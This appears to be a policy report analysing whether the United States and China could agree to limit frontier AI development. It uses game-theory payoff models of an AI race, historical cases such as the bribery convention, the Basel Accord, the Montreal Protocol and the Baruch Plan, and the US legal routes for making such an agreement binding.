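This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China doesn't build, the United States gets 70 by building and 30 by not building. If China builds, the United States gets −27.5 by building and −72.5 by not building. China faces the same choices, so both build and get −27.5 when they could each have had 30. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. With these payoffs, that would be rational for each country, even though it would leave both much worse off than if neither built.

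Inspections can make compliance worth more than cheating. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability d, and detection restarts the race. Cheating then has an expected value of 70(1 − d) − 27.5d, which falls below the 30 from compliance once d exceeds 40/97.5, or about 41 per cent. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes the same argument without numbers in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She thinks a pact can work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences for the cheater are severe enough.

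The 41 per cent figure assumes that inspectors catch the defector before it has gained anything. If it already has a large enough head start to win the resulting race 65 per cent of the time, that race is worth −7.25 to it, and the necessary detection rate rises to about 52 per cent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a defector then has more to lose by ending it.

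### How dangerous the technology has to be

If building alone is dangerous enough, a country that is sure the other will comply does better by complying too, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Cheating at a risk of p is worth 100 − 600p, which is less than the 30 from complying when p exceeds about 11.7 per cent. At 12 per cent, for example, cheating is worth 28. A country still wouldn't want to stop alone, because holding back while the other built would be worth −104, whereas a race would be worth about −54 even with a 15 per cent risk.

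*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, derives a general version of this threshold. If the outcome in which nobody builds is worth zero, the game changes when the odds of catastrophe equal the value of winning divided by the size of the loss from catastrophe. The threshold is a 50 per cent risk if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. In the worked example, catastrophe is five times as bad, which would give a threshold of 16.7 per cent. The example's threshold is instead 11.7 per cent because it assigns restraint a positive value.

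This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a country deciding whether to cheat on a compliant rival isn't in danger of losing. Fear of losing therefore doesn't create the temptation to cheat, though it does increase how much reassurance each side needs.

A third game, chicken, arises if building alone carries a 5 per cent risk but a race carries more than about 18.6 per cent. Each country would then rather trail than race, but would still prefer the other to give way. Two governments playing chicken might each delay signing, hoping the other would stop first. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, matches chicken to brinkmanship, the prisoner's dilemma to capability races, and the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices.

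In some models, the assumptions alone determine whether a country gains by signing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, which is weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. Since safety work slows capability growth, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. The formula omits catastrophe on the grounds that defeat by a rival is immediate while loss of control lies in the future. Some officials may well think this way, but under this formula restraint could never be worthwhile, however great the danger.

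*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that states put their survival first and believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. This belief is usually used to support racing, but the paper argues that it also implies a high risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. It concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game. That conclusion depends on governments accepting these dangers as readily as they accept the military advantage.

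Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave open whether the danger outweighs the advantage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for people on most economic and military tasks. In their basic model, two identical countries with the same information choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one develops AGI, but the other also receives some benefit.

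In this model, both countries are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Somebody always builds AGI in the model, so it is better evidence about pacing agreements than about a ban. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of such games and likewise concludes that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

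### Why a race might be more dangerous

The worked example assumes that a race doubles the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition could increase it. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e, the enmity between teams, is also between 0 and 1.

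Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the teams' enmity and μ is the importance of skill. Two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1 each choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity is halved, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. Raising μ can also increase safety, because recklessness is less useful when skill counts for more.

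In many cases, disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each team knows its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than the victory of its most hated rival. Governments that thought a disaster much worse than defeat would take more care. The teams in the model also can't sign an agreement, which is the option this section examines.

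*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a competition over time. Two states gain knowledge at random intervals, and in each period they decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A more capable version of the technology is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a shared disaster. As in the 2013 model, losing is worse when enmity is high, but it is always better than disaster.

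They find that a laggard with little capability, or only moderate hostility, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind will cut corners, because that is its only realistic chance of winning. The shared risk falls if it catches up. So if China is hostile enough and close enough, American measures that keep it slightly behind could leave it with the strongest motive to cut corners.

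Safety research can also increase the total danger in this model. In one numerical case, where enmity is fairly low, both states deploy their most capable version at every stage if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, the safest equilibrium is for both to hold back while one is ahead. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the total danger, because states that had held back would start to deploy. Once the technology is fairly safe, further safety gains do reduce the total danger. The benefit of an American-Chinese exchange of safety methods would be less certain without a limit on development.

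### When one country is ahead

A lead changes which countries want the treaty. Suppose that, in the worked example, the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the risk of the race falls to 5 per cent, since a comfortable leader has less reason to cut corners. The race is then worth 0.95 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50) − 25 = 41.5 to the United States, so it refuses a plain deal worth 30. The race is worth −44 to China, which would gain 74 from the deal.

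Washington refuses the plain deal by a fairly small margin. It would accept if it put the risk of the race above about 7 per cent, its chance of winning below about 72 per cent, or the value of winning below about 85. An American intelligence estimate that slightly changed any of these numbers could change Washington's position, even if Chinese policy stayed the same.

The value of winning is especially hard to estimate. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing presupposes that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to achieve world domination. If the winner only gets a few profitable years before others catch up, a value of 100 is too high. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, warn that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. The worse trailing would be, the more reason the leader also has to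 sign, because it could still lose. If trailing were worth less than about −110, Washington would sign even with its 80 per cent chance of winning.

The United States might not need a treaty to slow down if its lead were large enough. *America First*, a 2026 essay, observes that the need for coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could pace AI progress alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, the US lead would last longer under unilateral pacing than a simple race model suggests.

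*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* claims that China would have strong incentives to join if the United States slowed down first and offered reciprocal audits. That doesn't follow from the original payoffs, in which China would get 70 by building and 30 by joining if the United States stopped unconditionally. The claim becomes plausible if China thinks the risk of building alone is above about 11.7 per cent, or if the United States can credibly threaten to resume building.

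*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a different conclusion about who would hold out. It models two states that each choose once between racing, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing for maximum safety. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from a catastrophe. Each state's chance of winning depends on the larger state's lead and the uncertainty about the technology.

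When the states are level, W is 1 and uncertainty is low, the formulas from Roussel and colleagues have both states racing if C is below about 1.6. Above that, a mutual pause is stable. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it expects the other to, a world they call "trust". Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state leads by enough to have an 88 per cent chance of winning at equal levels of safety, it will pause whatever the laggard does once C exceeds about 1.35. The laggard continues to race until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, a cautious leader slows down and the laggard tries to overtake it, an outcome called "subversion". Reducing the winner's advantage lowers all these thresholds.

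The leader in the formula is more willing to pause than the United States is in the worked example, because a mutual pause in the formula doesn't take away the prize. Each state keeps its original chance of winning after both pause, but without the risk of catastrophe. The leader gives up nothing, so the laggard is the one with doubts. In the worked example, nobody wins if both sides pause, so the leader gives up the most. Washington would therefore accept a treaty that preserves its lead more readily than one that sets a common ceiling.

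### The case for side payments

A country that loses from a plain deal may still sign if the other country adds a concession. In the unequal example, the deal raises the countries' combined payoff from −2.5 to 60. If Beijing offered a concession that raised Washington's payoff by more than 11.5 and lowered its own by less than 74, both would be better off than in a race. That leaves wide room for a bargain, though what Beijing might actually offer is a separate problem.

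A concession large enough to persuade Washington to sign may be too small to make it comply. A concession worth exactly 11.5 raises the treaty's value to Washington to 41.5, the same as the race, so the threat of returning to the race would not deter it from cheating. Suppose that the concession costs Beijing as much as it is worth to Washington, x, and continues until inspectors detect a breach. If building alone is still worth 70 before counting the concession, the detection rate needed to deter cheating is 40/(28.5 + x) for Washington and 40/(114 − x) for Beijing. A larger concession therefore lowers the rate needed for Washington but raises it for Beijing. With a concession of 20, the rates are 82 per cent for Washington and 43 per cent for Beijing. With a concession of 40, they are 58 and 54 per cent.

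*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies a transfer in the opposite direction, from the leading country to the laggard. Its model is loosely based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. In the model, two countries accumulate AI knowledge until one reaches an unknown threshold for transformative AI, and their research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery for every new one it makes. If either country breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

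In this model, money wouldn't work as well as shared discoveries. A laggard that received a lump sum could keep it and go on racing. If the payments were regular, the leader would stop making them once it was far enough ahead not to fear the laggard. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. Stafford and Trager also find that such a bargain can survive imperfect monitoring.

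Whether a deal can work depends partly on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If small advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race. If they bring more benefit, and the stakes of transformative AI are high, a deal may work only when the gap is intermediate. In one numerical case, it works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and when it is three or more behind, the leader no longer thinks it worth paying. If small advances bring large enough benefits, no deal works at any gap.

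The leader pays the laggard here because the leader carries on towards transformative AI and only the laggard stops. Under a common ceiling, the leader gives up its expected victory, so the laggard would have to compensate it. A treaty that lets the United States keep a reduced lead falls between these cases and might need concessions from both sides. The argument against lump sums applies in each case, so concessions should arrive gradually and be easy to withdraw.

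### Objections to treating countries as players

States aren't single actors. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that domestic contests take place within the international one, and that a four-year presidential cycle rewards short-term decisions. Suppose a leader gives a future catastrophe only half its weight, so that it counts as −250. Building alone is then worth 82.5 and the race −2.5, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 41 to about 62 per cent. Personal motives could also matter. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* noted that building superintelligence quickly might save a decision-maker from dying of old age.

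A treaty can benefit a country overall and still fail because someone who can block or break it, such as the president, the legislature or a company, loses from it. This is a good reason to repeat the calculation for each of them. Some of their payoffs are easier to change than a country's. For instance, a government can fine a company that cheats, but anyone who fined the government of a great power would be unlikely to collect.

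Beliefs about risk also vary widely. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent figure on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Governments may not share those views or agree with each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which can arise when rivals invest different amounts in safety research and so hold different beliefs about safety. A country that put the risk of its own project at 2 per cent would value building alone at 88, even if it thought everyone else's projects were far too dangerous.

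The two countries don't have to agree on the numbers, however, as long as each prefers the treaty by its own estimates. In the unequal example, Beijing values the race at −44 if it believes the risk is 5 per cent and at −68 if it believes the risk is 10 per cent, so it wants the deal in both cases. The disagreement that matters is whether the risk is above or below Washington's threshold of 7 per cent. Joint tests of dangerous systems would be much more useful if they addressed a question like that one than if they were meant to produce a common view of AI in general.

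Private estimates are harder to deal with, because governments gain by misreporting them. If Washington privately put the risk at 8 per cent, it would value the race at 24.4 and be willing to sign the plain deal, but it could claim to believe 5 per cent to extract a concession. Beijing might suspect a bluff and refuse, and the two could then fail to reach an agreement that both wanted. One remedy is to pick a concession that would be acceptable under a wide range of beliefs, such as 40 in the example, and accept that one side may concede more than it needed to. Washington could also show that it takes the risk seriously by accepting burdensome limits at home, since a government that expected to win a safe race would be reluctant to accept them.

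Full disclosure could make a race safer or more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, so accurate information can reduce the danger. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, it can also make both sides more reckless by revealing that the race is close. They recognise, though, that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to establish. Inspectors could avoid some of this difficulty by reporting whether each country is under the limit but not how capable its best unreleased systems are.

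## Earlier US attempts to turn national restraint into international rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States tightened its own rules on foreign bribery, ozone-destroying chemicals and bank capital while foreign competitors carried on as before. It then pressed other governments to adopt similar rules, and all three efforts led to agreements. An earlier attempt failed: in 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb if every country accepted international control. These cases show what the United States had to threaten or pay, and how far it kept to its own rules. With only four hand-picked cases, we can't tell how often such attempts succeed.

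### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Germany, Britain and other exporting countries let their companies pay such bribes and deduct them from their taxes. American aircraft makers, weapons makers and large construction firms complained because they depended on government contracts. In a 1981 survey by Congress's auditors, more than 30 per cent of companies with foreign business said the ban had cost American firms sales. *Forbidden Payment*, an economic study, found that American business in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977 by four measures, while bribery did not fall significantly.

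The US government kept the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) but rarely enforced it. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, counts 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. She argues that the government deliberately kept prosecutions rare and settlements mild so that the cost to business would stay low enough to prevent repeal. A foreign government weighing a similar American promise on AI would want to see enforcement as well as a statute.

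The search for a treaty also took twenty years. Talks at the United Nations broke down over Cold War politics and whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In the trade talks of the 1970s, other countries didn't accept that corruption was a trade issue. Later, at the World Trade Organization, they wanted better access to the American market in return for accepting anti-corruption rules, and US negotiators refused to make concessions for something they regarded as a general principle.

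Countries finally reached agreement at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The Conversation's *Getting real about foreign bribery* attributes this to heavy American pressure. US officials leaked embarrassing information about countries that objected, promised trade sanctions against those that delayed, and threatened to expose corruption in those that still resisted. Brewster gives more weight to events in Europe, where bribery scandals had made the subject dangerous for politicians in Germany, France and Britain. General Electric and other companies that had decided to do business without bribes also lobbied for common rules. The two accounts are compatible, since a threat of exposure is more effective when voters are already angry.

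The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention opened for signature in December 1997. Article 1 requires each party to make it a crime to "offer, promise or give any undue pecuniary or other advantage" to a foreign official in exchange for business. Article 8 requires accounting rules that prohibit secret accounts and false records, where bribes usually leave a trace.

American enforcement then grew greatly, with 428 cases between 1997 and 2016. The ten largest fines averaged $484 million, and seven of them fell on foreign companies, led by Siemens of Germany at $800 million. Brewster attributes this growth to the treaty. She argues that foreign governments stopped obstructing American prosecutors and began helping them collect evidence, which let them pursue American firms and their foreign rivals alike. But some of the growth may have begun before the treaty was signed. Brewster dates more than 75 new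 investigations to 1998, yet one of the articles she cites for that number appeared in March 1997, nine months before the signing. Prosecutors may have been anticipating the treaty. A 2002 anti-fraud law also gave them new tools.

Two decades after the signing, the vast majority of other parties had little or no enforcement of their own, so the United States reduced its companies' disadvantage mainly by prosecuting foreign companies itself. It could do this because the American law also covers foreign companies that list shares in the United States. That power would be of little use against a Chinese AI laboratory with no American listing.

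The convention now has 46 parties, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, and China is not among them. The parties review one another's enforcement, and the country under review can't veto the findings. If it ignores them, the others can issue a press release or send a delegation.

The United States has since tested how much that restrains a powerful member. In February 2025 Trump ordered a pause in FCPA enforcement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) said American companies needed to gain "strategic commercial advantages around the world", an argument close to the complaint of the 1970s. The OECD (2025) recorded that other parties expressed concern and invited Washington to report back in June. The Justice Department lifted the pause that month, with guidelines that put more weight on American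 competitiveness. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counts seven enforcement actions for all of 2025, the fewest since the law firm began tracking them in 2010. Prosecutions continue, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes a guilty plea from that month. Still, a president was able to suspend most of the American side of the bargain by order, without leaving the treaty.

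### Bank capital

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with little capital can lend more for each dollar its owners put in and so charge less, but smaller losses will ruin it. In 1983, after several Latin American countries had struggled to repay their debts, Congress approved more money for the International Monetary Fund and in return demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks protested that they were already losing business to Japanese competitors under looser rules. Congress therefore tied the higher American requirements to the completion of an international agreement, according to the Cato Institute. This arrangement was closer to the proposed AI bargain than the bribery law was, because it made American restraint depend on foreign restraint from early on.

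Other countries came under pressure because their banks wanted to operate in New York and London. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common capital standard, which those banks had reason to fear they would have to meet. The Group of Ten industrial countries, which included Japan, settled the main terms of a wider agreement by the end of that year and completed the Basel Accord in 1988. It required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. For ordinary company loans, this meant that $8 billion of capital could support $100 billion of lending, compared with $200 billion at 4 per cent.

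Scholars disagree about whether the 1988 Basle Accord was a public good or a way of shifting costs onto Japanese banks. On the first view, every country is safer when the others' banks hold more capital, because a large bank's failure can spread across borders, but no country wants to tighten its rules alone. On the second, safety was partly a pretext. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) accepts the second view of the motive but finds that the attempt failed. Cheap funding had helped Japanese banks capture more than a third of international lending. If the accord had removed that advantage, their shareholders should have lost money, but they gained 31.63 per cent, while shareholders of other banks saw no significant change.

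Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who expects a shared limit to weaken a particular rival. It also does not rule out the first reading, because a rule can make banks safer even if its drafters wanted it for another reason.

By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had adopted the accord, far more than had negotiated it, although, as Quillin notes, it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically for it. It spread because regulators wanted to be seen enforcing the standard and banks wanted to be seen meeting it. That incentive is weaker in AI, because a laboratory that exceeds a compute cap may have a better product to sell, whereas a bank that ignores a capital standard looks risky to its lenders.

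### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont responded. The company had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

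American consumers turned against CFC sprays, several large brands dropped them, and federal agencies then moved to phase out non-essential uses in aerosols. European governments rejected this approach, so their producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and had more factories than they needed. For over a decade, they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation.

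DuPont resisted further limits for years. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to regulate other uses of CFCs, the company helped organise a trade association to oppose the plan. It also stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers wouldn't pay more for them while cheap CFCs were available. Meanwhile, new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation.

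In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Its cause was still in dispute, but the image of a hole alarmed the public, and DuPont's managers came to expect strict US rules. In 1986 the company's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September DuPont endorsed international limits.

The limits also suited DuPont commercially. Ordinary CFCs made little profit, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and were hard for small companies to make. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase because the chemical was a small part of the price, but the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also preferred a compromise among many countries to the faster phase-out that American regulators wanted, as long as the compromise gave its European competitors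 no advantage. Falkner (2005) concludes from the case that companies help to shape international rules because they control the technology the rules depend on.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required governments to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Stronger evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone followed within months. In London in 1990, governments changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000. The United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995.

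The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with non-parties. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that this was meant to stop producers from moving factories to countries outside the treaty. Because the main producers had joined, a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers.

A threat was not enough to bring poorer countries into the treaty. They pointed out that industrialised countries consumed over 80 per cent of CFCs, but poorer countries' consumption was growing fast enough to undo the treaty if they stayed out. They got a longer timetable and, in 1990, a Multilateral Fund to help them switch. *Montreal Protocol*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists phase-out dates for halons, a related group of chemicals in fire extinguishers, of 1994 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones. Poorer countries did not get compulsory licences for the substitutes,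 so DuPont and the other large producers kept their technical advantage.

By 2011 the parties had reduced their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent, and developing countries by more than 87 per cent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). The protocol now has 198 parties, made up of 197 states and the European Union. But consumption figures can miss illegal production. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol* describes donor countries' alarm when emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals, unexpectedly rose. Scientists could detect the increase in the air without entering factories, an advantage that AI inspectors won't have.

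### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A panel led by David Lilienthal, head of a government power company, proposed an international authority that would control the facilities and materials needed to make them. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would reduce its stockpile in stages, each only after the corresponding stage of international control was in place.

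Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within six months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto.

The Soviet Union objected, understandably, that it would have to admit foreign controllers while the United States still had its bombs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Most UN members leaned toward the United States, so the veto was the main Soviet protection against being outvoted. US officials were no more flexible. With Soviet troops threatening Europe and American forces going home, they never considered concessions on the plan's overall design.

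Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's archive showing that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. This was probably a tactical move, since a Soviet scientific adviser had recently warned that Moscow's position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In private, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without interference. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

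The UN commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none at the end of December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The table compares the cases on five conditions that could have helped an agreement. The entries are judgements, and several could reasonably be a little higher or lower.

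| Condition | Bribery | Bank capital | Ozone | Baruch Plan | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for the restricted activity | Yes: honest bids | Yes: more capital or less lending | Yes: new chemicals | None for a weapon | Partly: existing and specialised models |
| Visible violations | Rarely | Mostly, in bank accounts | Mostly, in trade and air samples | Not without inspectors | Partly: large data centres |
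| US market power over those outside | Strong | Strong, together with Britain | Strong, together with other producers | Little over Moscow | Strong in chips, weaker in models |
| Payments to those who join | No | No | Yes, for poorer countries | Knowledge, in stages | Possible |
| A narrow US lead, or none | Yes: US firms were losing sales | Yes: Japanese banks were gaining | Yes: US producers had lost sales | No: a monopoly | Probably |

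Market power is the condition that most clearly holds. The United States and a few partners control the supply of advanced chips, much as the first members of the Montreal Protocol controlled the supply of CFCs. But a trade ban deters only those who need the product, and it becomes less effective as China learns to make its own chips. A ban also does little about open-weight models. Violations are partly visible because a very large training run needs a large data centre, but air sampling can't detect a better algorithm or a small hidden cluster. Payments depend on political will, and Montreal is the only one of the four cases where money helped bring in countries that had less to gain.

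Substitutes are harder to judge. A company that can't train a larger model can still sell its existing ones, and some companies might prefer that to an expensive race. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such companies, since a rule rarely hurts every company in an industry equally. They also warn that the ozone case doesn't transfer to climate change, where the costs of action fall heavily on a few industries and the benefits are spread widely. A compute cap has the same problem, because laboratories and chipmakers would pay most of the cost. A government that wants military superiority may have no substitute for larger models.

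The US lead in frontier AI is probably narrow, if McGuire is right about China. In the three successful cases, though, American companies were already losing business to foreign rivals, partly because of American rules, and the United States sought a treaty to spread the burden. The United States has no comparable limit on frontier AI, and its laboratories are ahead. It would be offering to give something up later if others accepted controls, which is closer to Baruch's position. A binding domestic limit would make the AI case more like the other three, but the history of the bribery law suggests that companies would fight it and officials might not enforce it.

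The identity of the rival matters as much. Washington negotiated the bribery and banking agreements mainly with allies, and a country risked losing contracts if others cheated. The risk under an AI treaty could be defeat in war, if AI can give its owner a decisive military advantage. China did join the Montreal Protocol, but CFCs offered no such advantage. The ozone limits also didn't weaken as technology improved, because a CFC molecule does the same damage however it is made. A compute cap would weaken as developers learned to build more capable AI with the same compute.

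The response to the ozone hole is one encouraging precedent. Governments acted before scientists had settled what caused the hole, because it was frightening and easy to picture. A serious AI accident might have the same effect. The Hugging Face break-in has not had that effect so far. The September summit that followed it produced an incident channel but no limit on training.

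## What the United States would have to deliver

The US government would have to promise other governments that it will restrain American AI companies, and promise those companies that it will hold back their foreign rivals. A president can already do much to hold back rivals, mainly through export controls. Restraining American companies is harder because no existing federal law clearly lets the government limit what they train.

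### Three legal routes

The US Constitution uses "treaty" only for agreements that the president makes with the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, though in everyday speech the word covers any binding agreement between countries. If all 100 senators vote, approval takes 67 votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so reaching 67 would require at least 11 Republicans.

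The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement as an ordinary law. The United States joined NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, this way, and in 1972 Congress approved the first US-Soviet limits on missile launchers by joint resolution. Approval takes a simple majority in each house, but a minority in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. In practice, at least four Republicans would have to be among those 60. Congress has often promised in advance to hold a single vote on a trade deal, without amendments. A similar promise on AI would reassure other governments that Congress wouldn't rewrite the text after they had signed it.

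The president can make an executive agreement without a vote, but it can cover only what the president already has the power to do. A 1961 law also forbids the president from accepting militarily significant limits on the country's armed forces or weapons without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has settled whether a frontier model counts as a weapon, but an agreement that covered military laboratories could fall under this law.

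| Route | Approval | How a later president could leave | Effect on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | In practice, without asking Congress | Usually none without a separate statute |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each, usually 60 in the Senate | Probably without Congress, but the statute stays in force | The same statute can bind them |
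| Executive agreement | None | At will | Only through powers Congress has already granted |

None of these routes does much to stop a later president from withdrawing. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. When members of Congress sued Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end treaties. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before the United States left Open Skies, a treaty that let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal the next year without complying. Executive agreements constrain a later president even less. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump.

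A statute is more durable because it binds companies until Congress repeals it, even if the president withdraws from the accompanying agreement. The president can still stop enforcing it, as Trump did for some months with the ban on foreign bribery. Congress could guard against this by letting states or injured parties sue companies that exceed the limits.

The need to bind companies also affects the choice of route. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a treaty isn't enforceable domestic law unless its own terms or a statute make it so, and that the president can't make it enforceable by order. Fines, prison terms and inspectors' right to enter a data centre would almost certainly need a statute. A president who had persuaded 67 senators to approve the treaty would therefore still need both houses to pass a bill.

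A single law that approved the agreement and imposed its limits on companies would avoid this, so approval by both houses is the most practical route. The law could also suspend the limits if a foreign party broke its own limits. That would reassure the laboratories, but the president could easily abandon the agreement if he alone decided whether a breach had occurred.

### What binds the laboratories now

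California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but none of the laws limits the size of a training run. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic supported all three, as Amodei recounts in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Federal AI rules have changed with the president. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report AI training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

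The US government has strong powers over dealings with foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Gordon Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. An order like this can restrict who uses a model, but it doesn't stop the company from training the next one.

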